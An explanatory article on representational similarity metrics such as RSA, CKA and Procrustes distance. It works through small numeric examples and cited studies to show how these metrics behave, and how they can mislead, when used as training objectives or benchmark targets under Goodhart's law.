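# Goodhart's law and representational similarity metrics used as training objectives

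## What do representational similarity metrics measure, and why might optimizing them fail?

A representational similarity metric takes the internal responses of two systems to the same stimuli and returns one number for how similar those responses are. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. Neuroscientists use these metrics to test computer models of perception against brain recordings and to compare species. Machine-learning researchers use them to track how a network changes during training or to test whether wide and narrow networks learn different things.

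In that work, researchers use the score to measure systems that already exist, but it can also serve as a target. A researcher can train a network to raise its similarity score against a brain, keep the highest-scoring of several hundred models, or enter a model in a public ranking. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. Similarity metrics are an obvious candidate for this problem because one number summarizes thousands of responses, and many quite different sets of responses produce the same number.

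### Representations, and why units do not match up

A system's representation of a set of stimuli is a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. To fill it, a researcher presents the stimuli and records how strongly each unit responds to each one. The units can be artificial neurons in a layer of a network or, in a brain, single neurons, recording sites or voxels (the small volumes that a scanner resolves).

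Subtracting one matrix from the other, the simplest comparison, rarely makes sense because two systems seldom have the same number of units, and even when they do, the units come in an arbitrary order (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*). In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) named the need to pair each model unit with a recording channel as a main obstacle to testing models on brain data.

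Four stimuli and two made-up systems of two units each are enough to show the difficulty.

| Stimulus | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Horse | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In system A, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles and unit 2 separates small things from large ones. In system B, unit 2 separates animals from vehicles, while unit 1 groups the cat with the truck and the horse with the bicycle. Correlating each unit in A with the same-numbered unit in B gives zero for both pairs, although both systems distinguish animals from vehicles.

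Most metrics first center the data by subtracting each unit's average response over all stimuli, which removes baseline activity. The cat's response goes from (7, 4) to (2, 1) in A and from (4, 6) to (1, 2) in B. The matrices X and Y in the formulas below are centered.

The principal components of centered data are directions in response space, ordered by how much of the variance across stimuli lies along each. A's first principal component is the animal–vehicle direction, with 80% of the variance, and its second is size, with the other 20%. B also has 80% of its variance along an animal–vehicle direction, but the other 20% lies along its odd grouping. The participation ratio measures effective dimensionality as the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It is about 1.5 for both A and B, rather than 2, because the second component has less variance than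 the first.

### Five metrics

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty ways to compare representations. Most of the work on optimized scores uses five of them or close variants.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** avoids pairing units by comparing distances between stimuli. For each system the researcher computes the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, which gives a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and then correlates the two RDMs:

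RSA(X, Y) = correlation of the entries of RDM(X) with those of RDM(Y)

Each pair enters once. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the example gives these values:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–horse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cat–bicycle | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| Cat–truck | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Horse–bicycle | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Horse–truck | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| Bicycle–truck | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.94. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, is 0.50, because the small disagreement between 4.00 and 4.47 counts as much as the large gap between 2 and 4. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations for brain data because a scanner may distort distances nonlinearly while keeping their order.

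**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, works from similarities instead of distances. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K is the inner product of A's responses to two stimuli, positive when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. Then

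CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) · tr(L²))

where tr(KL) amounts to multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding up the products. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, treated as two long lists of numbers, and runs from 0 to 1. In the example the cat's row is (5, 3, −3, −5) in A and (5, 3, −5, −3) in B. The products add up to 64, the other three rows give 64 each, and the total is 256. The squared entries of either table add up to 272, so CKA is 256/272, or 0.94.

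**Procrustes distance** goes back to the responses themselves and turns one cloud of points onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared entries. The minimum has a closed form, d² = tr(K) + tr(L) − 2S, where S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Each singular value measures how strongly the two systems vary together along one matched pair of directions. In the example, S is 16 and each trace is 20, so d is √8, about 2.8.

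**Normalized Bures similarity** uses the same ingredients to give a score between 0 and 1:

NBS(X, Y) = S / √(tr(K) · tr(L))

The example gives a score of 16/20, or 0.80. Harvey and colleagues proved that this score is the cosine of the angle left between the two clouds after the best rotation, so the score and the angular form of Procrustes distance can each be computed from the other. CKA differs from this score mainly in squaring the singular values before adding them.

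**The regression score**, or neural predictivity, is the usual choice for comparing a network with recorded neurons. The researcher fits a linear map B from the network's units X to the recorded responses Y on some of the stimuli, and computes on the rest

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

This score is the share of the variance in the recordings that the network's units predict. Many studies add a penalty on large regression weights (ridge regression). The score is not symmetric, because predicting neurons from a network is a different problem from predicting the network from neurons. Four stimuli are too few to hold any out, but a fit on all four gives 0.80, because A's units predict B's animal–vehicle unit perfectly and B's other unit not at all.

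One pair of systems has thus scored anywhere from 0.50 to 0.94. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found disagreement between metrics on real data. It compared recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex, and the ranking of the networks depended on the metric. This is partly because each metric is designed to ignore certain differences, such as a rotation of the whole response space.

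### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1 against brain data, because brain responses vary from trial to trial and from person to person. The noise ceiling is the expected score of such a model. For RSA, Nili and colleagues bracket it with two estimates. Correlating each subject's RDM with the average over all subjects gives an upper estimate, which is too high because the average includes that subject. Correlating each subject's RDM with the average of the others gives a lower estimate. A model that falls well short of the ceiling needs improvement. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, the experiment needs better data.

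A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that the data at hand cannot reject such a model, but more data might reveal its faults. The ceiling is also valid only for a model that has not learned from the noise. A network trained on the same recordings used to score it can fit their noise and score higher than the true model would.

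### What a score implies about function

People who want a network to resemble a brain usually want functional similarity, meaning the same outputs, errors and reactions to changes in the input, as well as a similar arrangement of responses. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives a link between similarity scores and function, although its initial answer to what a score implies about function is "Potentially, not very much", citing recurrent networks that solve a task by similar dynamics with different geometry. The link involves decoding tasks, each of which assigns a target value to every stimulus. For each task, the best linear readout of the target is found from each system, with a penalty on large weights. The two readouts are multiplied stimulus by stimulus, and the products are summed and then averaged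 over random targets. After normalization, the result is exactly linear CKA.

CKA measures how well two systems agree on average over all possible linear readouts, but a system in use may depend on only a few of them. In the example, a readout trained to classify stimuli as animal or vehicle gives identical results from A and B, but one trained to decode size works in A and returns zero for every stimulus in B, because no linear combination of B's units carries size. The CKA of 0.94 is correct as an average but does not reflect that failure. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams also define the worst-case agreement over tasks, which is zero here.

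They found Procrustes distance to be stricter. A small distance guarantees that the average readouts are close, but the converse holds only when the effective dimensionality is low. Both results concern linear decoding and don't address what the rest of a network does with the decoded information. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot generally expect representational and functional scores to correlate. If two networks behave differently and their final layers don't account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. However, networks with quite different internal representations can still produce the same outputs.

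### From a metric to a training loss

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that says how badly it is doing. A similarity metric enters as an extra term:

total loss = task loss + λ × (1 − similarity)

The task loss might be a smooth version of the error rate at naming objects. At each step, the network processes a batch of stimuli, the program compares a chosen layer's responses with the target system's responses to the same batch, and gradient descent changes the weights to lower the total loss. The number λ sets the weight of similarity relative to the task. At zero the target has no influence, and at a very large value the task has almost none. For a distance such as Procrustes, the distance replaces 1 − similarity. A plain rank correlation can't be used because ranks change in jumps, which leaves gradient descent without a slope to follow.

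The target depends on the purpose. Neuroscientists who want brain-like models use brain recordings. Researchers who want a network to organize the world as people do can use human judgments. Nili and colleagues note that an RDM can be built from people's ratings of how dissimilar two objects are, or from how often people confuse them. In knowledge distillation, the target is a teacher network, and a student network learns to copy its internal responses as well as its answers. An early version, which Kornblith and colleagues mention, penalized the squared difference between the activations of a thin, deep student and a wide, shallow teacher. Later versions train the student to match the teacher's relations between stimuli, similar to those RSA compares.

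In each case, researchers hope that matching internal representations will also give the model human-like errors, resistance to misleading inputs, or the teacher's skill, but the loss includes only the similarity score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the remark from monetary economics through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that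 which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. For similarity scores, the weak form would be a network whose CKA rises while its behavior stays the same, and the strong form would be a network that gets worse at what the score was meant to track.

The usual classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who describe four mechanisms.

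*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest measured value also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a laboratory scores 100 versions of a network against a small set of recordings, and true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.02. The top version will score about 0.07 above the average, and about half of that lead will disappear on new recordings. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

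*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Among networks that learned ordinary tasks, a high CKA with a brain area may well go along with shared information. Cloos and colleagues instead adjusted random numbers directly until their CKA score approached 1. When the target was recordings from a monkey's frontal eye field, a decoder still recovered the task context less well from the high-CKA data than from the neurons. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, calls this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can come suddenly as optimization gets stronger.

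*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose the designers of system B double the output of its animal–vehicle unit and halve the weights that later layers apply to it. B's CKA with A rises from 0.94 to 0.97, but its behavior stays exactly the same and it still has no linear code for size.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the story, perhaps apocryphal, of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. With similarity metrics, the second party is a competitor who wants a high rank, knows which recordings and metric determine it, and chooses the layer and preprocessing that score highest.

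The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional variant does not look like what the original law was about. The second objection matters for similarity scores because the regressional variant, in which the top scorer wins partly by luck, is an ordinary statistical problem that new recordings expose. New recordings from the same area may not help with the extremal and causal cases, in which the score is accurate but leaves out something important.

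### Where the pressure comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing states from intervening to create new ones, which affects how far a score can diverge from its purpose. Gradient descent is a form of intervention because it changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the score. It can therefore produce responses that ordinary training would not, so we should expect causal and extremal failures.

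Picking the highest-scoring model from a pool optimizes a metric less strongly than training on it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. The main worry is that noise inflates the top score, although a large and varied pool may also contain unusual models. Researchers can also select stimuli. Keeping only the images on which a favored network agrees with the brain raises its score without changing the network.

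A leaderboard can lead a whole research community to optimize a metric over years. The best-known example is Brain-Score, which ranks vision models by their fit to brain and behavioral data. Entrants copy designs that scored well, and some may train models directly to improve the published metric. The ranking can lose meaning even if nobody cheats. A laboratory that tests twenty layers of its network and reports the best one has already used the benchmark for selection, and the next laboratory starts from that result.

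## Which differences between two representations can each metric not see?

Every similarity metric gives a perfect score to some pairs of representations that differ. This is partly deliberate, since a useful score can't depend on the arbitrary order of the units. A metric's invariance class is the set of transformations that leave its value unchanged. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a metric can't distinguish two representations if a transformation in this class turns one into the other. When the metric is used as a loss term, that term is the same for all representations with a perfect score, so which of them a network ends up with depends on its starting weights, architecture and any other loss terms.

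The main classes, from loosest to strictest, are invertible linear maps, rotations with uniform scaling, and permutations of units. System A from the earlier example has an animal–vehicle unit and a size unit. Its centered responses are (2, 1) for the cat, (2, −1) for the horse, (−2, 1) for the bicycle and (−2, −1) for the truck. The table compares A with altered copies of itself to show how the classes differ. The last column gives the average correlation between units after the best one-to-one pairing.

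| Change to A | Regression | CKA | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the responses by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Make the size unit ten times as strong | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |

Strengthening the size unit leaves the last column at 1 only because correlation ignores each unit's scale. A matching score based on distances would get worse.

### Invertible linear maps

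An invertible linear map multiplies the responses X by a square matrix A that has an inverse. It can rotate the cloud of responses and stretch or squeeze it along different directions, but it can't flatten any direction completely. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each system, along which the responses correlate best. It gives the same value before and after such a map. Ordinary regression does too, as long as the map is applied to the predicting system and not to the recordings.

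The usual argument for invariance to an invertible linear map A is that the next layer of a network can undo it. If that layer has weights W, then applying weights A⁻¹W to XA gives the same output as applying W to X.

Regression gives a perfect score to every network whose unit activations X can be linearly combined to reproduce the recordings Y, so that Y = XB for some matrix B. This includes networks that carry the recorded features at a thousandth of the strength of everything else, and networks with any number of extra features that the brain area lacks. CCA between systems of equal width gives a perfect score only if each system's units are linear combinations of the other's.

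Kornblith and colleagues proved that a metric invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as stimuli. Let X and Y be two representations of n stimuli with p units each, where p is at least n, and suppose that in each the responses to the n stimuli are linearly independent. Then X can be extended with p − n more rows to an invertible square matrix X′, and Y can be extended to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. The metric must therefore give X and Y the same score against every target, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random one.

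The four-stimulus example shows this. A's two units predicted B's responses with a score of 0.80. If A gains a third unit that responds 1 to the cat and 0 to everything else, the score rises to 1, while CKA between A and B stays at 0.94. The score rises because B's odd unit, which groups the cat with the truck, equals four times the new unit, minus half of A's animal–vehicle unit, minus A's size unit (all centered). Four centered stimuli allow only three independent patterns of response, and A now has three, so it would predict any other responses to these stimuli just as well, including random numbers.

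Held-out stimuli and a ridge penalty both weaken the objection. A unit that responds only to the cat doesn't help predict the response to a fifth stimulus. To use a feature that is a thousand times weaker, the regression needs weights a thousand times larger, which the penalty discourages, so stretching the predicting units changes a ridge regression's score but rotating them does not. A training loss may lack these protections. If a program fits and scores the regression on the same batch of 256 images, a layer with 512 units will usually have a loss of zero before training starts.

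Kornblith and colleagues also argue that stretching a representation affects gradient descent, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance. They tested the metrics on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for the layer in one network that was most similar to a given layer in another. The corresponding layer scored as most similar 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with regression, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of CCA. But on Transformer networks, at one of the four points where they measured responses, the same two versions of CCA did better than linear CKA, with 85.3% and 87.8% compared to 78.6%.

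### Rotations with uniform scaling

CKA gives a perfect score only when X = cYQ, where c is a positive number and Q is a rotation or reflection. If one system has fewer units, it is padded with units that are always zero. The same condition applies to Procrustes distance once both representations are scaled to the same overall size. A perfect score therefore requires all angles between responses and all ratios of distances to match, which rules out both the thousandfold weaker feature and the extra unit for the cat.

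RSA misses somewhat more differences than CKA. A Pearson correlation between RDMs is unaffected by a constant added to every distance, and a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose a network memorizes the stimulus set by gaining one extra unit per stimulus, each responding only to its own stimulus and all with equal strength. These units do nothing for new inputs, but they increase every squared distance by the same amount. The order of the distances doesn't change, so a rank-based RSA score of 1 stays at 1, while CKA would normally fall.

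Metrics that are unaffected by rotation also cannot detect which features are encoded by single units. In the original A, the second unit alone separates small things from large. In the rotated copy, the first unit gives about 2.1 for the cat, 0.7 for the horse, −0.7 for the bicycle and −2.1 for the truck, and the second gives −0.7, −2.1, 2.1 and 0.7. A threshold at zero on either unit still separates animals from vehicles, but no threshold on either unit separates small things from large. A later stage that reads both units can recover size by adding them.

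Metrics that ignore rotations can miss differences in tuning curves, which neuroscientists often use to describe how strongly each neuron responds across a range of stimuli. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry. To illustrate this, they applied a random rotation across the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. A metric that ignores rotations gives the outputs of the original and rotated filters a perfect score, although individual filters in the two sets pick out different patterns.

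### Matching single units

The strictest common metrics replace the rotation in Procrustes distance with a permutation:

d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖

where P only reorders units. A perfect score then requires the same tuning curves in both systems, up to their order and whatever shift or scale the preprocessing removes. Khosla and Williams extended this to systems of different sizes by soft matching, which treats the problem as one of shipping goods. Each of the Nx units in one system has 1/Nx of a load to send, each of the Ny units in the other must receive 1/Ny, and the cost of a shipment grows with the squared difference between the two tuning curves. The distance is the square root of the lowest total cost.

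The requirement that every unit send and receive its share matters if the score becomes a target. Semi-matching, a simpler method, pairs each unit in X with its best partner in Y and lets partners repeat. In an example from Khosla and Williams, two networks have a semi-matching score of 0 with each other, but each scores 1 with a third network that contains the units of both. A designer could therefore raise the semi-matching score just by widening the network.

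A strict metric is worth using only if systems share privileged axes, which are directions in response space that belong to single units and recur from one system to the next. Khosla and Williams found that single-unit tuning is preserved above chance in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. CKA and Procrustes distance can't detect whether a model shares that tuning.

### Readers and unfamiliar inputs

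Even within a small invariance class, a change in the representation matters to anything that reads it with fixed weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. They then let the weights drift randomly among those solutions, which changed the hidden responses while the network kept solving its task. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden responses quickly lost accuracy because, unlike the network's own output layer, it had not adjusted to the changes. A model layer with a perfect Procrustes score could fail in the same way if someone connected it directly to the later stages of the target system.

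In the same experiment, networks that computed the same function had only slightly higher regression scores on average than networks that computed different ones. The type of solution mattered most, in particular whether the hidden layer also carried inputs that the task didn't need. RSA reliably reflected function only among solutions that kept the hidden responses and weights as small as the task allowed, because the task then determines the whole table of similarities.

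Without such a constraint, a network's hidden responses can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. They then adjusted the units' responses to 1,024 images until the matrix of responses looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

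All these metrics, including the strictest, depend only on the stimuli in the test. Suppose one pixel is black in every image. The network's weights from that pixel can then take any value without changing X, so you can't tell from even a perfect one-to-one match how the network will react when the pixel lights up. Braun and colleagues added random weights along such unused input directions. The network behaved as before on clean images, but noise in the input now raised its error on test images. Their other ways of expanding the network did not have this effect.

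### When a strict metric misses shared features

A low score can also mislead, because two networks may represent the same features but mix them differently across their units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units if only a few of the features occur in any one input. Each feature has its own pattern across the units, and each unit takes part in several features.

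Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how mixing features within units affects one-to-one matching. If one system has a separate unit for each feature and the other's units each mix n features equally, the best pairing gives a correlation of 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features. The score also falls when both systems mix features equally but group them differently. If one combines feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, matched units share only one feature and correlate at 0.5.

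They then trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. For the features that both networks in a pair had learned, almost every unit's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They separated the features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. The soft-matching score then rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 units but fell for the pair with 8, possibly because those two networks had learned few features in common.

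The results on full-sized image networks were mixed. After the autoencoder step, soft matching between two copies of ResNet50, a convolutional network, fell at an intermediate layer but rose at a deep one. Regression from the networks to human visual cortex improved by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new features instead of uncovering existing ones, because nobody knows the true features of a large network.

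A looser metric does not solve the problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives what RSA and CKA measure when each system's responses are a linear mixture of the same uncorrelated features. Both scores approach the cosine similarity between two tables, one per system, that record how much the patterns for different features overlap. The scores therefore depend on how each system mixes its features, even when the features are identical. If two systems mix n features at random into m units, and m is much smaller than n, the expected score is about m/n, so two systems that encode the same 1,000 features in 50 units each would score about 0.05. Regression scores fall in a similar way.

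In their simulations, which mixed features at random, some pairs of representations that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs had compressed their features more heavily. A network trained with a similarity loss could therefore start with a low score even if it already had all of the target's features, and training would then push it to copy the way the target mixes them. Random mixing is close to a worst case, since networks with similar architectures may mix features in similar ways.

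### Does a hard task make the choice of metric unimportant?

So far we have assumed that a network has real freedom within an invariance class. Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that a hard enough task removes most of that freedom. They build on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions will be more alike.

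Yamins and Nayebi prove a theorem about two networks, A and B, that solve the same task. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) that loses no information turns the inputs to A's units into the inputs to B's units, for every input in the task. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling. By the theorem, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for all units that the task uses.

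The proof for ReLU networks relies on the kink in the nonlinearity. When the input to one of A's used units crosses zero, the unit switches on or off, and the slope of the next layer's responses changes abruptly, leaving a crease there. An affine map that loses no information can't create a crease or smooth one away, so if such a map connects the two networks at the next layer, their creases must lie in the same places. The place where a linear function equals zero determines the function up to scale, so B contains a rescaled copy of each used unit in A. If B's inputs were A's rotated by 45°, its creases would run diagonally across A's, and the two networks would no longer be weakly aligned one layer later.

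If no network of the given design can solve the task with fewer than m used units in the layer, and A's layer has d units, then at least m/d of A's units have a partner. For example, if the task requires 300 units and the layer has 400, at least three quarters have a partner. In an approximate version of the theorem, this bound is reduced by a term that grows with the errors in weak alignment.

Yamins and Nayebi also describe a result they call zippering, which requires weak alignment only at the final layer. If every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others, strong alignment spreads from the final layer back through the network, except for a set of weights with zero probability under a smooth distribution. Good performance on a hard task would then be enough to determine the tuning of single units, and they conclude that the search for the right metric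 is "a bit moot".

That conclusion applies better to regression and single-unit matching than to RSA and CKA. Two networks can have the same set of tuning curves but different numbers of copies of each, and this difference changes the distances between stimuli. Yamins and Nayebi say that such task-irrelevant differences can dominate a raw RSA score, and they propose removing them before comparing. They also predict that among networks that perform well, ridge regression should track behavior better than RSA or CKA. An earlier comparison by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many poorly performing networks in that sample.

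Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, dispute that hard tasks fix a network's representation when it has spare units. They found that in ReLU and similar networks with one hidden layer, a designer can add, duplicate or rescale units without changing the output for any input. For example, a designer can add units that copy the hidden layer of a different network and set their outgoing weights to zero. As the responses of these units are made stronger, the RSA score between the two networks approaches 1, even if the networks compute different functions.

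With enough spare units, a network that computes any given function can have an RSA score arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 against any reference, including brain recordings. RSA here correlates inner products instead of distances. The result requires that no stimulus be a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. This condition typically holds when the stimuli outnumber the input dimensions by at most one. For 100 stimuli, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are always enough. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network with many redundant weights may still use most of the units in each layer, and they cite the continuing gains from larger language models as a sign that added capacity is useful. They leave it to future research to measure how close real networks and brains are to the minimum number of units.

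A network trained directly on a similarity loss is unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. The loss usually applies to one layer and a limited set of stimuli, whereas the theorem requires alignment at two adjacent layers, or at the final one, over all the inputs of the task. A designer could come closer to meeting these conditions by applying the loss to adjacent layers and using many varied stimuli. When the target is a brain area, the theorem also requires that the brain be a minimal solution to the same task with a comparable nonlinearity, and that the recordings include all the units that matter.

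Minimality is a more serious difficulty. Units with no outgoing weights do not contribute to the task, so ordinary training does not favor them, and a penalty on large weights tends to remove them. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights that still compute the function eliminates these units and, under further conditions, leaves a single possible geometry. A similarity loss works against that penalty because it rewards units that resemble the target, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. Each unused unit also increases d without increasing m, which weakens the guarantee.

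A wide layer can easily reproduce a target's responses to a few hundred images, so the difficulty that the theorem requires has to come from the task loss, not the similarity term. But a large λ reduces the influence of the task loss. If the task loss is strong enough and the network close enough to minimal, the theorem implies that the network would align with any other minimal solution even without the similarity term, so that term would add little.

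## Why do a few large dimensions decide the score?

CKA, Procrustes distance and regression all give more weight to principal components with more variance. In trained networks, a few components usually account for most of the variance, so a model that matches those few can score well even if the rest of its responses are unrelated to the target. How well it scores depends on how strongly the metric favors high-variance components.

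### What a score loses when one component is noise

Cloos and colleagues calculated the effect of corrupting a single principal component. They took a set of responses X, replaced its pattern along the kth component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered copy with the original.

CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of components, one from each system:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbⱼ²)

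Here aᵢ is the variance of X's ith component and uᵢ is its pattern across the stimuli, scaled to length 1. For Y, these are bⱼ and wⱼ. The inner product ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for uncorrelated ones. Each intact component in the copy matches its original and adds aᵢ² to the numerator. With many stimuli, the noise is almost uncorrelated with every original component, so component k adds almost nothing. The denominator doesn't change because the noise has the same variance. This gives

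CKA ≈ 1 − aₖ² / Σaᵢ²

The numerator of normalized Bures similarity is a sum of singular values, and each intact component contributes aᵢ instead of its square:

NBS ≈ 1 − aₖ / Σaᵢ

The angular Procrustes score rescales this angle to run from 0 to 1:

angular score = 1 − (2/π) · arccos(NBS)

The arccosine is very steep near 1. If NBS is below 1 by a small amount ε, the angular score is below 1 by about 0.9√ε, so a shortfall of 0.01 in NBS becomes a shortfall of 0.09 in the angular score.

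Suppose a target has four components with variances 80, 10, 5 and 5. The losses add up when several components are noise.

| Components replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with variance 5 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The one with variance 10 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All three small ones | 0.977 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| The one with variance 80 | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

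A model that matches only the first component has a CKA of about 0.98, although three of its four components are noise. A regression that predicts the target from this model would have an R² of 0.80, because R² weights each component by its share of the target's variance.

When a similarity metric is part of a training loss, the reward for learning a component is how much matching it lowers the loss. Matching the first component lowers 1 − CKA from about 1 to 0.02, and matching one of the smallest then lowers it by only 0.004. If the similarity term has a weight of 1 and learning that small component raises the task loss by more than 0.004, the total loss goes up. With NBS, matching the same component would lower the similarity loss by 0.05.

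The arccosine preserves order, so it can't change which of two models scores higher on NBS. But it does change training, because the gradient of the angular score grows as the match improves, so the last small components still have some influence relative to the task loss. The same rescaling of CKA would turn 0.977 into 0.86.

Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on five sets of monkey recordings by disrupting one component at a time. As predicted, the drop in CKA grew with the square of the component's variance, and the drop in NBS grew linearly with it. When they jointly optimized CKA and the angular Procrustes score against recordings from the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

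That guarantee depends on the variances in the data. If a target has one component with 10% of the variance and 900 components with 0.1% each, replacing the largest component with noise leaves NBS at 0.90 but lowers CKA to 0.08, because CKA squares the variances and so gives the 900 small ones little weight. CKA can therefore be the stricter score when the mismatch is in the largest component.

### Small components that carry information

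The low weight on small components would be harmless if they held only noise. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) using BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier (a probe) to tell positive from negative sentences using what remained. For each metric, they recorded when the distance from the intact layer first exceeded the typical distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

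| Metric | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80% on the intact layer, and guessing would give 50%. CKA did not show a larger difference than the one between seeds until only about 23 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

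The cutoffs partly reflect how sensitive each metric is to the random seed. Under projection-weighted CCA, which favors directions that contribute more to the layer's output, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured how well each distance tracked differences in probe accuracy across many representations. When the representations differed in seed and in the number of deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they differed in seed and layer depth, CKA did best, with 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, and projection-weighted CCA did worst, with 0.76 and 0.83. Weighting large components heavily helps when the small ones mostly reflect random initialization.

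A network can also compute a feature perfectly and still give it little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on new inputs, and its last layer read both out in the same way. Yet the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer, and the nonlinear feature for about 5%. Squaring these variances turns a ratio of about ten to one into about a hundred to one.

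RSA misleadingly rated a network that computed both of these features as very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In another comparison, RSA rated networks trained on the same set of hard tasks as less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy tasks. A model could therefore match a target better than a second network trained on the target's own tasks would, without computing the target's hardest features.

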